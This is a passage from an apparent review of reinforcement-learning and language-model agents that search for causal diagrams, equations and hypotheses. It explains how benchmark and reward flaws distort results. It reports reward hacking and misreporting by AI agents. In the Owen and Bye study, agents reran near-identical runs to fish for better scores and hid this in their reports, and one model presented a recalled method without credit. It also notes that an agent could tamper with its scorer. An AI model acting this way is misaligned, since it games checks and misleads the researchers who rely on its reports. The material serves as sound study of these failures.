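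Physicists can also learn about the space a policy has searched by studying the policy. Anzalone cites work by Krippendorf, Kroepsch and Syvaeri, who examined their agent's learned strategies and found previously unknown correlations between properties of string theories. The theorem that Halverson, Nelson and Ruehle proved after watching their agent is a stronger example, because the proof holds however the agent found the pattern. Crispim Romão and King accept that a network stores such information explicitly, while a genetic algorithm leaves it scattered among the theories it has tried. They add that reinforcement learning might explore a space more thoroughly given enough time and computing power.

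Explaining the masses of the quarks and leptons is a single, fixed problem, so a trained policy has little use once the list of theories exists. Training one makes more sense when physicists expect many related problems, or want to learn how good theories are built as well as which ones fit.

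## Proposing causal diagrams from data

In many sciences, researchers are trying to learn which variables affect which. A causal diagram shows a proposed answer, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. It is called a directed acyclic graph because the arrows have directions and never form a loop. The direction of an arrow matters in practice. For example, a drug that blocks protein A will also reduce protein B if A activates B, but will leave B unchanged if B activates A.

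Two variables allow three causal diagrams, one for each direction of the arrow and one with no arrow. Three variables allow 25, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. With 12 variables there are about $5.22\times10^{26}$, far too many for any computer to score one by one.

### An agent that draws arrows

Zhu, Ng and Chen (2019), in *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the first agent to search this space. Each round of training has four steps:

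1. A neural network reads a random sample of the data and gives a probability for every possible arrow.
2. The program draws each arrow, or leaves it out, according to its probability.
3. A regression predicts each variable from its proposed causes.
4. The evaluator turns the errors of these regressions into a reward, and a policy gradient makes the arrows of high-scoring diagrams more probable.

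The reward is

$$R=-\left[S_{\text{BIC}}+\lambda_1 I+\lambda_2 h\right]$$

where $S_{\text{BIC}}$ is the BIC, here with a charge for each arrow. The other two terms penalise loops. If A and B are correlated, each helps to predict the other, so a diagram with arrows both ways fits better than any legitimate one.

The term $I$ is 1 if the diagram contains a loop and 0 otherwise, so a diagram with a single loop gets the same penalty as one with arrows both ways between every pair. With $I$ alone, the agent gains nothing from removing a loop unless it is the last one. The term $h$ increases with each loop, but long loops add very little. A loop between two variables adds about 1.09, and a single loop through 12 variables adds 0.000000025. Zhu and colleagues therefore used both terms and raised their weights during training. When the weights were too large at the start, the agent settled early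 on loop-free diagrams that fitted the data badly.

They tried two versions of the score. With $m$ measurements of $d$ variables, $k$ arrows, and $\text{RSS}_i$ as the squared error left over for variable $i$, the versions are

$$S_{\text{separate}}=m\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{\text{RSS}_i}{m}+k\ln m\qquad\qquad S_{\text{equal}}=md\,\ln\frac{\sum_i\text{RSS}_i}{md}+k\ln m$$

The first lets every variable have its own amount of random noise. The second assumes that all variables have the same amount.

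The main test used simulated data with 12 variables, 5,000 measurements and linear relationships. Each pair of variables had a 50% chance of being linked, and the noise was equal throughout. The error count is the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to reach the true diagram.

| Noise | Separate-noise score: arrows found | Errors | Equal-noise score: arrows found | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
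| Bell-shaped (Gaussian) | 66% | 22.2 | 100% | 0 |
| Not bell-shaped | 71% | 17.4 | 100% | 0 |

In one run, the agent reached the true diagram after generating 683,784 different graphs. A standard method that also used BIC, but improved a diagram one arrow at a time, found only about a quarter of the arrows, so the learned search was clearly better at finding good scores. The test favored the agent in one respect, because the program deletes arrows with an estimated strength below 0.3 from the final diagram, and every true arrow had a strength of at least 0.5.

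With 30 variables and noise that was not bell-shaped, the equal-noise agent averaged 19.8 errors. NOTEARS, a widely used method that uses calculus to adjust all the arrows at once, averaged 17.2.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the agent on real data, using 853 measurements of 11 proteins and other signalling molecules in cells. Biologists' accepted diagram of these molecules has 17 arrows. The best version of the agent proposed ten arrows, of which seven were right. Its diagram had 11 errors, compared with 17 for a diagram with no arrows. This total implies that two of the three wrong arrows joined the right molecules in the wrong direction.

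### Searching over orderings

Later systems build diagrams in a way that rules out loops. In *Ordering-Based Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2021), the agent lists the variables one after another, and only earlier variables may cause later ones. The program then removes arrows that contribute little. Twelve variables have 479 million orderings, far fewer than the $5.22\times10^{26}$ possible loop-free diagrams. Because BIC is a sum over variables, the agent can also receive part of the reward after each choice, and it learned faster that way than with a single reward at the end.

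*Reinforcement Causal Structure Learning on Order Graph* (2022) shrinks the search again by treating partial lists of the same variables as one state, which leaves 4,096 states for 12 variables. Its policy estimates the probability of each ordering, which suits a problem where several answers may fit.

*Reinforcement Learning for Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2024) presents ALIAS, an agent that generates the whole diagram at once instead of building it in steps. It outputs one number for each variable and one for each pair of variables. The pair's number determines whether the two are linked, and the arrow runs from the variable with the lower number to the one with the higher. Every set of numbers gives a diagram without loops, and any such diagram can be produced this way.

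The table gives the average number of errors on linear simulated data with equal noise. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the last two from Duong and colleagues.

| Variables | Arrows (about) | Zhu's agent | Ordering agent | ALIAS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 17.8 | 4.4 | not tested | 14.2 |
| 100 | 200 | did not converge | 18.6 | not tested | 66.2 |
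| 30 | 240 | 180.6 | 82.4 | 0.2 | 67.6 |
| 200 | 400 | could not run | could not run | 2.0 | 9.6 |

Reinforcement learning appears to account for part of the gain. Duong and colleagues kept the same encoding but replaced the policy with a calculus-based optimiser. On diagrams with about 20 arrows, the optimiser made 8.6 errors at the best of 12 settings, while the reinforcement learning agent made none. The optimiser had to use a smooth approximation of a yes-or-no decision, so it was not a strong baseline.

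Newer work has moved towards other kinds of search. *MARLIN* (2026), for example, uses several agents to build up a diagram incrementally.

Progress on the protein data has been much slower. Eight of the nine arrows ALIAS proposed were right, but it made nine errors in total, mostly by leaving out accepted arrows. Wang and colleagues reported 11 errors for their ordering agent, the same number as Zhu's, but it made 14 or 15 when Duong and colleagues reran it. The best agent still misses about half of the accepted arrows, despite near-perfect results on simulated diagrams many times larger.

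### Three diagrams with the same score

Suppose that A causes B and B causes C. Let A be random noise with a variance of 1, let B equal A plus new noise with a variance of 1, and let C equal B plus new noise with a variance of 1. The variances of A, B and C are then 1, 2 and 3. If all the noise is Gaussian, four candidate diagrams leave these errors per measurement:

| Diagram | Error for A | Error for B | Error for C | Product | Sum |
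|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A ← B ← C | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3 | 1 | 4.17 |
| A ← B → C | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| A → B ← C | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The separate-noise score adds the logarithms of the errors, so the errors affect it only through their product. The first three diagrams have the same product and the same number of arrows, so they score exactly the same. The fourth scores about 405 points worse with 1,000 measurements.

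More data would not distinguish the three diagrams. They all imply that A and C are unrelated once B is known, and this is the only restriction that any of them places on linear Gaussian data. Each diagram can therefore produce the same data as the others, with different arrow strengths and noise. Statisticians call such a group a Markov equivalence class. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) note in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that a chain of 50 variables belongs to a class of 50 diagrams.

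This limit is largely hidden in standard tests, because most randomly drawn diagrams have few equivalents. In one of Zhu's experiments, no class of equivalent diagrams had more than five members. Kugler and colleagues compared FLOP, a program that can identify only the class and then picks a member at random, with a method designed to find every direction. FLOP made fewer errors on random diagrams with 50 variables. On chains of 50 variables, it still linked the right pairs but did worse than the other method because it guessed the directions.

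Zhu's separate-noise agent averaged 22.2 errors on Gaussian data. The classes are too small for ties to explain all of these errors, so its search probably also failed to reach the best-scoring diagrams.

### What can break the tie

One option is to assume more about how the data arose, for example that every variable has the same amount of noise. The sum of the errors then helps distinguish between diagrams, and in the table it is lowest for the true chain. Peters and Bühlmann proved in 2014 that, for linear Gaussian data, this assumption is enough to identify the whole diagram.

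Non-Gaussian noise can also reveal causal direction. The errors of a linear regression are independent of the cause when the regression runs in the true direction, but in the wrong direction they still depend on the supposed cause, even though they are uncorrelated with it. The evaluator has to test for that dependence, which squared errors do not measure. Zhu's linear agent was rewarded only for small squared errors and few arrows, so its perfect result on non-Gaussian data must have come from the equal noise. Curved relationships with added noise usually reveal direction too, and a known order in time rules out arrows from later variables to earlier ones.

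Kugler and colleagues point out that these assumptions are often untestable and that researchers tend to choose among them by convention.

Interventions rely less on assumptions than passive measurements do. Suppose an experimenter forces B to a new value. In the true chain only C responds, in the reversed chain only A responds, and in the fork from B both respond. This one experiment distinguishes three diagrams that no number of passive measurements could tell apart. *PACER* (2026) uses the same kind of policy gradient to train a distribution over diagrams on data from many interventions. *Causal Process Models* (2025) cites CORE, a 2024 system that applies reinforcement learning to causal discovery and in which the agent takes an active part in the interventions.

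### Reading the answer from the units

The equal-noise score has a weakness of its own, which a case with two variables makes plain. Let A cause B, and let $r$ be their correlation. A diagram with an arrow from A to B leaves all of A's variance unexplained and a share $1-r^2$ of B's. The reverse diagram leaves all of B's variance and the same share of A's. The difference between the two totals is

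$$\text{Error}(A\to B)-\text{Error}(B\to A)=r^2\left[\text{Var}(A)-\text{Var}(B)\right]$$

The arrow with the smaller error always runs from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one, regardless of which one is the cause.

In the chain above, A and B have variances of 1 and 2, with $r^2=0.5$. The true arrow, from A to B, leaves an error of 2 and the reverse leaves 2.5, so the true arrow earns the higher reward. If A is a length in centimetres and someone records it in millimetres instead, its variance rises to 100. The true arrow then leaves an error of 101 and the reverse leaves 52, so the agent would earn a higher reward for saying that B causes A.

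*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed how much this matters for benchmarks. In a typical simulation, a variable's variance comes from all its causes plus its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Arrow strengths usually lie between 0.5 and 2 in size, and two-thirds of them exceed 1. A strength above 1 makes an effect more variable than its cause unless other routes cancel out the increase.

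They called the pattern varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 0.5 means that variance carries no information about the causal order, and a value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance recovers the order. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their simulated linear data and was 0.57 in the protein data.

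To test how well a program could do using the pattern alone, they wrote a deliberately simple one called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each from the ones before it, and drops the weak arrows. On the raw data it matched NOTEARS and another leading method, GOLEM.

When the data were standardised, with every variable rescaled to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and the equal-noise version of GOLEM became far worse and recovered neither the true diagram nor its equivalence class. Sortnregress did no better than a random ordering. Standardising removes no information that methods that ignore units rely on. In the three-variable example, it changes the sum of errors to 1.83 for both chains and the fork, so the three diagrams tie again.

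### Does this apply to the agents?

Reisach and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but Zhu's equal-noise score contains the same sum of squared errors as NOTEARS. Two of Zhu's other results fit the explanation. In linear data, the agent still found 93% to 94% of the arrows when the simulated noise was unequal, which violated the score's assumption. In a test with curved relationships, where Zhu and colleagues normalised the data first, the equal-noise agent made 12.0 errors and the separate-noise agent made 6.2. The curved relationships may account for part of that reversal, so the test does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

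ALIAS used the equal-noise score for its linear tests, and Duong and colleagues left those data unstandardised because "variances should remain equal". This was legitimate, since the simulated noise was equal and the theorem applied. But the near-zero error counts depend on the noise being equal, which a scientist would rarely know. In some tests, Duong and colleagues also widened the arrow strengths to between 2 and 5 and described the result as more challenging. This may have strengthened the variance clue, since Kugler and colleagues found that larger strengths made sorting by variance more accurate, at least on chains.

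The agents do not always depend on the clue. With curved relationships and the separate-noise score, ALIAS made 0.8 errors on diagrams with about 40 arrows.

### Replies and newer benchmarks

Standardising a benchmark removes the differences in variance but leaves other traces of the causal order. In the three-variable chain, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C, and changing the units affects neither. Reisach and colleagues showed that guessing that causation runs in the direction of rising correlations beats chance on simulated chains. A later program sorts variables by $R^2$, the share of each one's variance that the others explain. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) notes that rescaling does not change this share.

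Some researchers have responded with simulators that aim to avoid such patterns from the start, including the one in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025). Others keep the pattern and measure it, as in *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmark for data recorded over time. Its raw form had a varsortability of 0.93, and sorting by variance scored 0.93 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a specialised method. The benchmark now includes standardised versions and uses variance sorting and random ordering as controls.

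Kugler and colleagues object to treating the pattern purely as a defect. If causes in some field really do vary less than their effects, they see no reason why a method shouldn't use that fact, just as other methods use equal noise. They cite a study by Lohse and Wahl as evidence that some real data have such patterns. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Lohse and Wahl's work. Two real systems, a river network and a laboratory device, lay at opposite extremes, so the tendency in simulations looks unrealistic. The two readings are compatible, because a pattern that is strong in one system and reversed in another is useful only to someone who already knows which kind of system they have.

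Kugler and colleagues also suspect that no benchmark can be neutral. For instance, one way of removing the variance pattern weakens the effective links between variables, which disadvantages methods that rely on detecting those links. They recommend varying each assumption gradually and reporting where a method fails.

### Reward hacking or a flawed benchmark?

The variance pattern is a flaw in the benchmark. An agent that exploits it there is not hacking its reward, because on those data a higher reward does mean a more accurate diagram. The agent also does not need to tamper with anything, since the pattern is in the data it was given.

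The same reward can be hacked when the units are arbitrary, as they are for most real measurements. In the millimetre example, the agent raises its reward by reversing a correct arrow, which is reward hacking as defined earlier. Standardising the data prevents this error, but for linear Gaussian data it leaves the agent with diagrams that fit equally well.

As in equation search, the benchmark score is a proxy that researchers optimise when they choose and publish methods. Reisach and colleagues describe the pattern as perhaps inadvertent, and it could favour methods that rely on the variables' units without anyone cheating.

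## Language-model agents that propose and revise hypotheses

Petersen and colleagues' network starts its search for an equation with no information about what the variables stand for, so it would treat measurements of bacteria and of a spring the same way. A large language model trained on a great deal of text about both can suggest a growth law for the bacteria before it receives any measurements. Researchers now build language-model agents that run such a model in a loop with tools for executing code and analysing data. The agent can inspect the measurements, write a hypothesis, check how well it fits and try again.

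The hypothesis space also grows to include anything the model can write as text or code, so it is no longer limited by a fixed list of symbols, charges or arrows. The model's training still makes familiar ideas more probable than strange ones. The model may also remember the answer from its training, a problem that a network starting from scratch doesn't have.

### Hypotheses in plain words

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, applied a fit reward to hypotheses in ordinary language. One of their tasks was to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. Their program, HypoGeniC, shows a language model a few labelled reviews and asks it for hypotheses about how the two kinds differ. The program then goes through more reviews one at a time, and the model predicts each label using the hypotheses that currently have the highest rewards. If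 too many of those hypotheses lead to a wrong label, the review goes into a pool. When the pool is full, the model writes new hypotheses to explain the reviews in it, and the program keeps the hypotheses with the highest rewards, old or new.

The reward for hypothesis $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{c_i}{n_i}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples on which the program has tried the hypothesis, $c_i$ is the number it got right, $t$ is the number of examples so far and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first part is the fit reward. The second is a bonus for hypotheses with few trials, borrowed from an algorithm for multi-armed bandit problems. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $t=110$, a hypothesis that was right on 70 of 100 examples has a reward of 0.81. One that was right on 6 of 10 has a reward of 0.94, so it takes priority for testing. The reward only decides which hypotheses to test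 and keep. It does not train the language model.

On held-out data, HypoGeniC beat the same language models given three solved examples by 13.9 points on hotel reviews, 3.3 points on predicting which of two headlines drew more clicks, and 24.9 points on predicting which of two tweets people shared more. Zhou and colleagues note that the tweet figure is too high because a model's safety mode interfered with the comparison. On an artificial task with one correct rule (customers buy shoes that match their shirts), the gain was 31.7 points.

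A hypothesis stated in words yields predictions only when it is applied to data, and here a language model applies it. Hypotheses from GPT-3.5 gave 75.3% accuracy on the hotel reviews when Claude 2.1 applied them, but only 57.3% when GPT-3.5 did. Unlike the fit of an equation, the fit reward therefore depends on both the hypothesis and the model that applies it.

### SR-Scientist, step by step

Xia, Sun and Liu (2025), in *SR-SCIENTIST*, returned to equations but let the language model do much more of the work. In older systems of this type, such as LLM-SR, the model only proposed equations inside an evolutionary search that people had designed. SR-Scientist's agent decides for itself what to do next:

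1. The agent receives a dataset and a target for the average percentage error, at first 0.1%.
2. With a data-analysis tool, it runs code of its own, for example to calculate correlations or to look for patterns in the residuals.
3. It writes an equation as code and leaves gaps for up to 10 constants. A second tool fits the constants and reports the error.
4. It revises the equation or goes back to the data, for up to 25 turns.
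5. A store keeps the equations with their errors. The next round starts with the best few from the store, and with a stricter target if the agent met the last one.
6. After 40 rounds, or once the error is tiny, the program submits the equation that best fits the data the agent could see.

The store of equations is necessary because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When Xia and colleagues removed it, the share of problems that one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, solved to within 1% fell from 49% to 36%. When they kept the store but gave the model random equations from it instead of the best ones, the share fell to 26%.

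Removing the data-analysis tool had the largest effect on the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose share fell from 64% to 36%. This model tended to analyze the residuals in detail and sometimes worked out constants directly from the data, whereas the Qwen models used about 80% of their tool calls to score equations.

### A reward from hidden data

The methods described so far work with an ordinary language model. Xia and colleagues also trained one, Qwen3-Coder-30B, by reinforcement learning on 1,024 artificial problems. This training produces a single policy that the agent can use on new datasets, whereas Petersen's method trains a new network for each dataset.

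For each problem, the agent sees one part of the data, and the evaluator calculates the reward from the other part. If $s$ is the percentage error of the best equation in the episode, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\lg s_{\max}-\lg s}{\lg s_{\max}-\lg s_{\text{goal}}}$$

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. Here $\lg$ is the logarithm to base 10, $s_{\max}$ is 100% and $s_{\text{goal}}$ is 0.1%. An error of 10% therefore earns 0.33, an error of 1% earns 0.67 and an error of 0.1% earns the full 1. Each tenfold improvement is worth the same, so the agent has something to gain even when its equations are still poor. A reward that rose in a few steps instead of smoothly gave worse results.

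The program runs the agent eight times on each problem, compares the eight rewards, and makes actions from the runs with higher rewards more probable. This comparison replaces the baseline $b$ in the ordinary policy gradient.

Scoring on hidden data improves on most of the fit rewards used in equation search. An equation that matches chance patterns in the visible data earns less reward on the hidden data, so training should favour strategies that generalise. The protection is weaker when the agent is used on a new dataset, because the program then picks the final equation by its fit to the visible data. An agent that runs its own code also has more ways to raise its score, such as tampering with the scoring program, than a network that only picks symbols.

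After training, the model solved 40.9% of problems to within 1%, up from 32.3%. A general-purpose model of about the same size gained a similar amount, and two smaller models each gained about five percentage points. Even after training, the two smaller models did worse than they had untrained in LLM-SR's fixed search. Letting a model plan its own work seems to help only if the model is capable enough.

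### Keeping the answer out of the model's memory

A language model that has read Kepler's third law can write it down without looking at the data, so nobody could tell recall from discovery on a test with famous formulas. Xia and colleagues therefore used LSR-Synth, 129 artificial problems from the LLM-SRBench benchmark. Each equation adds unfamiliar terms to familiar ones, such as an extra force that no textbook includes in the equation for a spring. Two subject experts checked that the equations still made scientific sense.

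They rejected another part of the same benchmark, LSR-Transform, because the agent reached a very small error on nearly half of its problems in the first round. They suspected the model had memorised those equations. Early success doesn't prove memorisation, since some of the problems may just be easy, but it was a sensible reason to leave that part out.

The artificial equations also have a weakness, because Xia and colleagues built their training problems in much the same way as the test problems, using the same four sciences and adding two to four terms together. Two of the researchers removed training equations that looked too much like test equations, which prevents direct copying, but the agent could still learn patterns in the test, such as that the answer is usually a short sum. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the unfamiliar terms in the training problems, and terms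 invented by one language model may be easier for another to guess than terms found in nature.

### Close fits, few exact equations

The table shows the percentage of the 129 problems on which each method's predictions were within 1% or 0.1% of the true values, after dropping the worst 5% of predictions. The last column gives the percentage of equations identical to the true one.

| Method | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Exact equation |
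|---|---|---|---|
| SR-Scientist with GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 7.0 |
| SR-Scientist with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.1 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| LLM-SR with GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| LLM-SR with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.1 | 18.1 | 5.4 |
| PySR | 29.5 | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| uDSR | 29.5 | 12.4 | 0.8 |

With GPT-OSS-120B, the agent matched about half the datasets to within 0.1%, but it found the true equation for only 9 of 129. With Qwen, the agent and LLM-SR both had an average $R^2$ of 0.998, so there was almost no room to improve on the usual measure of fit.

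The lead in exact equations is also small, with nine correct answers against six for PySR, a program that uses no language model. The lead in accuracy is much larger and more convincing.

Petersen's original method scored zero on both measures of accuracy, but this is weak evidence of how well it works, because Xia and colleagues limited its formulas to nine symbols and its search to 100,000 candidates. Petersen and colleagues had allowed 30 symbols and 2 million candidates.

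Xia and colleagues also tested the equations outside the range of the data, and when they made their own problems, they set aside the 500 points with the latest times or the highest temperatures for this. SR-Scientist did best out of range with most of the language models, though with the untrained Qwen3-Coder-30B it fell slightly behind PySR. Training improved its out-of-range results too, which suggests that the agent had learned more than how to match points close to the ones it was given.

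When Xia and colleagues added random errors to the visible data, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, every method got worse. SR-Scientist stayed ahead, but they list its large drop in performance as a limitation. The training problems had contained no such errors, so the agent had not learned in training to distrust a close fit.

### Rewarding surprise instead of fit

All these agents need someone to choose what to explain. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses its own questions. Given a dataset and no goal, it proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data and uses the result to propose the next one. It makes no new measurements. Rewarding fit would work poorly here, because the agent could keep earning rewards by confirming obvious facts, such as that tall people weigh more. Agarwal and colleagues instead reward results that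 change the probability the language model assigns to a hypothesis.

To measure a belief, the program asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts the yeses. It does this once with the hypothesis alone, which gives $k_{\text{prior}}$, and once with the test results added, which gives $k_{\text{post}}$. (For GPT-4o, the main model in the study, $n$ was 30.) Let $\theta$ be the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The counts turn into two distributions over $\theta$:

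$$P(\theta)=\text{Beta}(1+k_{\text{prior}},\;1+n-k_{\text{prior}})$$

$$P(\theta\mid\text{result})=\text{Beta}(1+k_{\text{prior}}+k_{\text{post}},\;1+2n-k_{\text{prior}}-k_{\text{post}})$$

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, and the mean of $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ is $a/(a+b)$. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two distributions:

$$\text{BS}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\theta\mid\text{result})\,\|\,P(\theta)\big)$$

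The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The reward is 1 if the mean belief crosses 0.5 in either direction, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model outputs yes 24 times out of 30 before the test and 3 times out of 30 after it. Its mean belief falls from 25/32 (0.78) to 28/62 (0.45), so the agent earns a reward. If the model output yes 10 times after the test, the mean would be 35/62 (0.56) and the agent would earn nothing, although the model had largely changed its answer.

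The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one grows out of earlier hypotheses and their results. To decide where to grow it next, the program gives every hypothesis $H$ a score:

$$\text{UCT}(H)=\frac{\text{surprises in the branch below and including }H}{N(H)}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(H)}}$$

$N$ counts visits, and $C$ sets the weight of exploration. As in HypoGeniC, the first term favours hypotheses that have done well, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. Starting at the top, the program follows the highest scores down the tree until it reaches a hypothesis that has room for another branch. The language model writes a new hypothesis there, other agents test it, and the program passes the reward back up to every hypothesis above it. The permitted number of branches grows with the number of visits, so the search cannot concentrate entirely on one early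 success. Like HypoGeniC, the system uses the reward to guide its search and doesn't train the language model.

Agarwal and colleagues ran it on 21 real datasets from biology, economics, finance and the behavioural sciences, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprising results than the other search methods and came first on 17 of the datasets. When o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, replaced GPT-4o, the method no longer had an advantage over a simple search that always extends the most successful branch. The reward may therefore matter more than this way of searching.

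Human ratings support that reading. Raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field found 67% of the results surprising. When the program instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, the figure was 11%. Comparing the model's beliefs before and after a test is evidently a much better way to find surprising results than asking the model what is surprising. But the raters spent only about a minute on each hypothesis, and a result can surprise them without being true.

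### How to be surprised by nothing

Bayesian surprise depends on the model's prior belief, so a poor prior makes the reward easy to earn. If the model has a false belief about fish, facts that every fish biologist knows will score as surprising. That reward then favors further search in the same part of the tree. The model doesn't learn from the correction, because the program prompts it for its prior belief with only the hypothesis. The same misconception can therefore earn the reward again in slightly different words. A separate step removes duplicates, but only after the search has ended.

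A faulty analysis can also earn the agent a reward. If the model rightly believes that two things are related, but a bug or a weak test hides the relation, its belief falls below 0.5 and the result counts as a surprise. Most surprises in the study were shifts from belief to disbelief. Many may be sound, but tests too weak to detect real effects would produce the same pattern. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged 98% to be valid and faithfully coded. This check would catch bugs, but not necessarily a correctly coded test that had too little data.

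The formula also rewards trivial changes on hypotheses about which the model has no clear belief. If the model answers yes 16 times before the test and 13 times after it, the mean belief moves from 0.53 to 0.48, which earns the same reward as a complete reversal. A model that answers at random both times is rewarded on about 35% of hypotheses.

An agent trained on this reward could learn to word its hypotheses so that they sound likely but turn out false. The hypothesis "Income rises with education" would earn no reward, but a version with a plausible but wrong detail added might. This is less of a risk in AutoDiscovery because it doesn't train the model that writes the hypotheses, although successful branches do influence what the model writes next. Agarwal and colleagues describe surprise to a language model as only a proxy for novelty to people. They also warn that the agents sometimes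 use variables that are not in the dataset, which can produce false findings if nobody checks.

### Learning from its own investigations

AutoDiscovery ends each run with the same model it started with. *DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains its model on records of its own past work, mostly in medicine and biology. Each hypothesis has four parts: a claim, a plan for investigating it, criteria for interpreting the results, and rival explanations. One agent chooses directions, others write and revise hypotheses, and a critic compares the hypotheses without knowing which agent wrote each one.

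The reward comes from the critic. A rating system called TrueSkill, designed for ranking players of games, turns the critic's preferences into a score for each hypothesis. The program then divides the credit among the pieces of work that contributed, since one agent may have proposed the claim and another may have added a useful control. The total credit for piece of work $i$ is

$$w_i=\min\Big(W_{\max},\;\sum_h b_{ih}\Big)$$

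where $b_{ih}$ is its share of the credit for hypothesis $h$ and $W_{\max}$ is an upper limit. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the actions in each piece of work, in proportion to the credit. This is close to the way Petersen's network learned by imitating its best formulas, except that no step compares a prediction with a measurement. Zhong and colleagues say themselves that the ratings do not give the probability that a hypothesis is true.

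They began with 15,792 records, kept 2,397 for training and repeated the process for two rounds. The average quality score, which GPT-5.6 Sol assigned, rose from 4.86 to 5.18 and then to 5.39. The individual scores moved in different directions:

| Quality | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | 4.00 | 6.20 |
| Rival explanations | 4.44 | 5.98 |
| Suitable data available | 3.73 | 4.99 |
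| Importance | 6.48 | 6.04 |
| Novelty | 4.87 | 4.58 |

The agent learned to plan its investigations better, but its questions became a little less important and less original. The share of episodes that opened a new question also fell, from 21.7% to 5.0%. Refining an existing proposal is probably a more reliable way to score well with a critic than trying a new idea. If the goal is discovery, the fall in novelty is a warning about this reward, even though the average score rose.

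Doctors, medical students and doctoral researchers rated 292 proposals without knowing which model had written them. They judged that 41% of the trained model's revisions were improvements and 12% made things worse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 31% and 32%. The trained model and GPT-6 Luna both scored 2.31 out of 4 for advance over known work. The reported ratings don't include the model before training, so they cannot confirm the rise from 4.86 to 5.39.

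Zhong and colleagues also looked for later publications that supplied something concrete for developing or testing each hypothesis. They found one for 6.3% of the trained model's hypotheses, against 2.5% for GPT models and 2.3% for Claude. The comparison with Claude is unreliable because its proposals were very long and the program read only the beginning of each, so few reached the final judgment. Among proposals that did, the two models' success rates were almost equal, at 20.8% and 20.0%. The study produced only hypotheses and plans, so whether any of the claims are true remains unknown.

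### When agents have to match a human discovery

Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They asked the agents to invent a method for training language models, and compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

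On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method made training much slower, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

When their ideas failed, both agents reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their written reasoning shows that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports described their methods at length as if they were new and effective. Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking, though they leave open how far the agents meant to deceive. A scientist would therefore have to check every claim, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed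 to save.

Newer models had probably read the human paper during training, but this helped them less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Remembering a formula is enough to solve an equation-finding problem, but these agents lacked the skills needed to make a remembered training method work in practice.

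This test covered one invention in one field, and the agents were general models not trained for the task. Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two case studies and argues that success on narrow tasks with easily checked answers is weak evidence of ability in open-ended research. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. Three days later, however, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress in the skills that AI research requires, and growing difficulty in measuring them.

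## How a long search finds patterns in noise

Repeating a training run, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did, can raise the best score by luck alone. Scoring millions of formulas on one dataset has the same effect on a much larger scale.

### The best of two million

Suppose a dataset has 100 measurements of pure noise and one unrelated predictor. Their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely they follow a straight line. Over many such datasets, it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for $n=100$. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.08.

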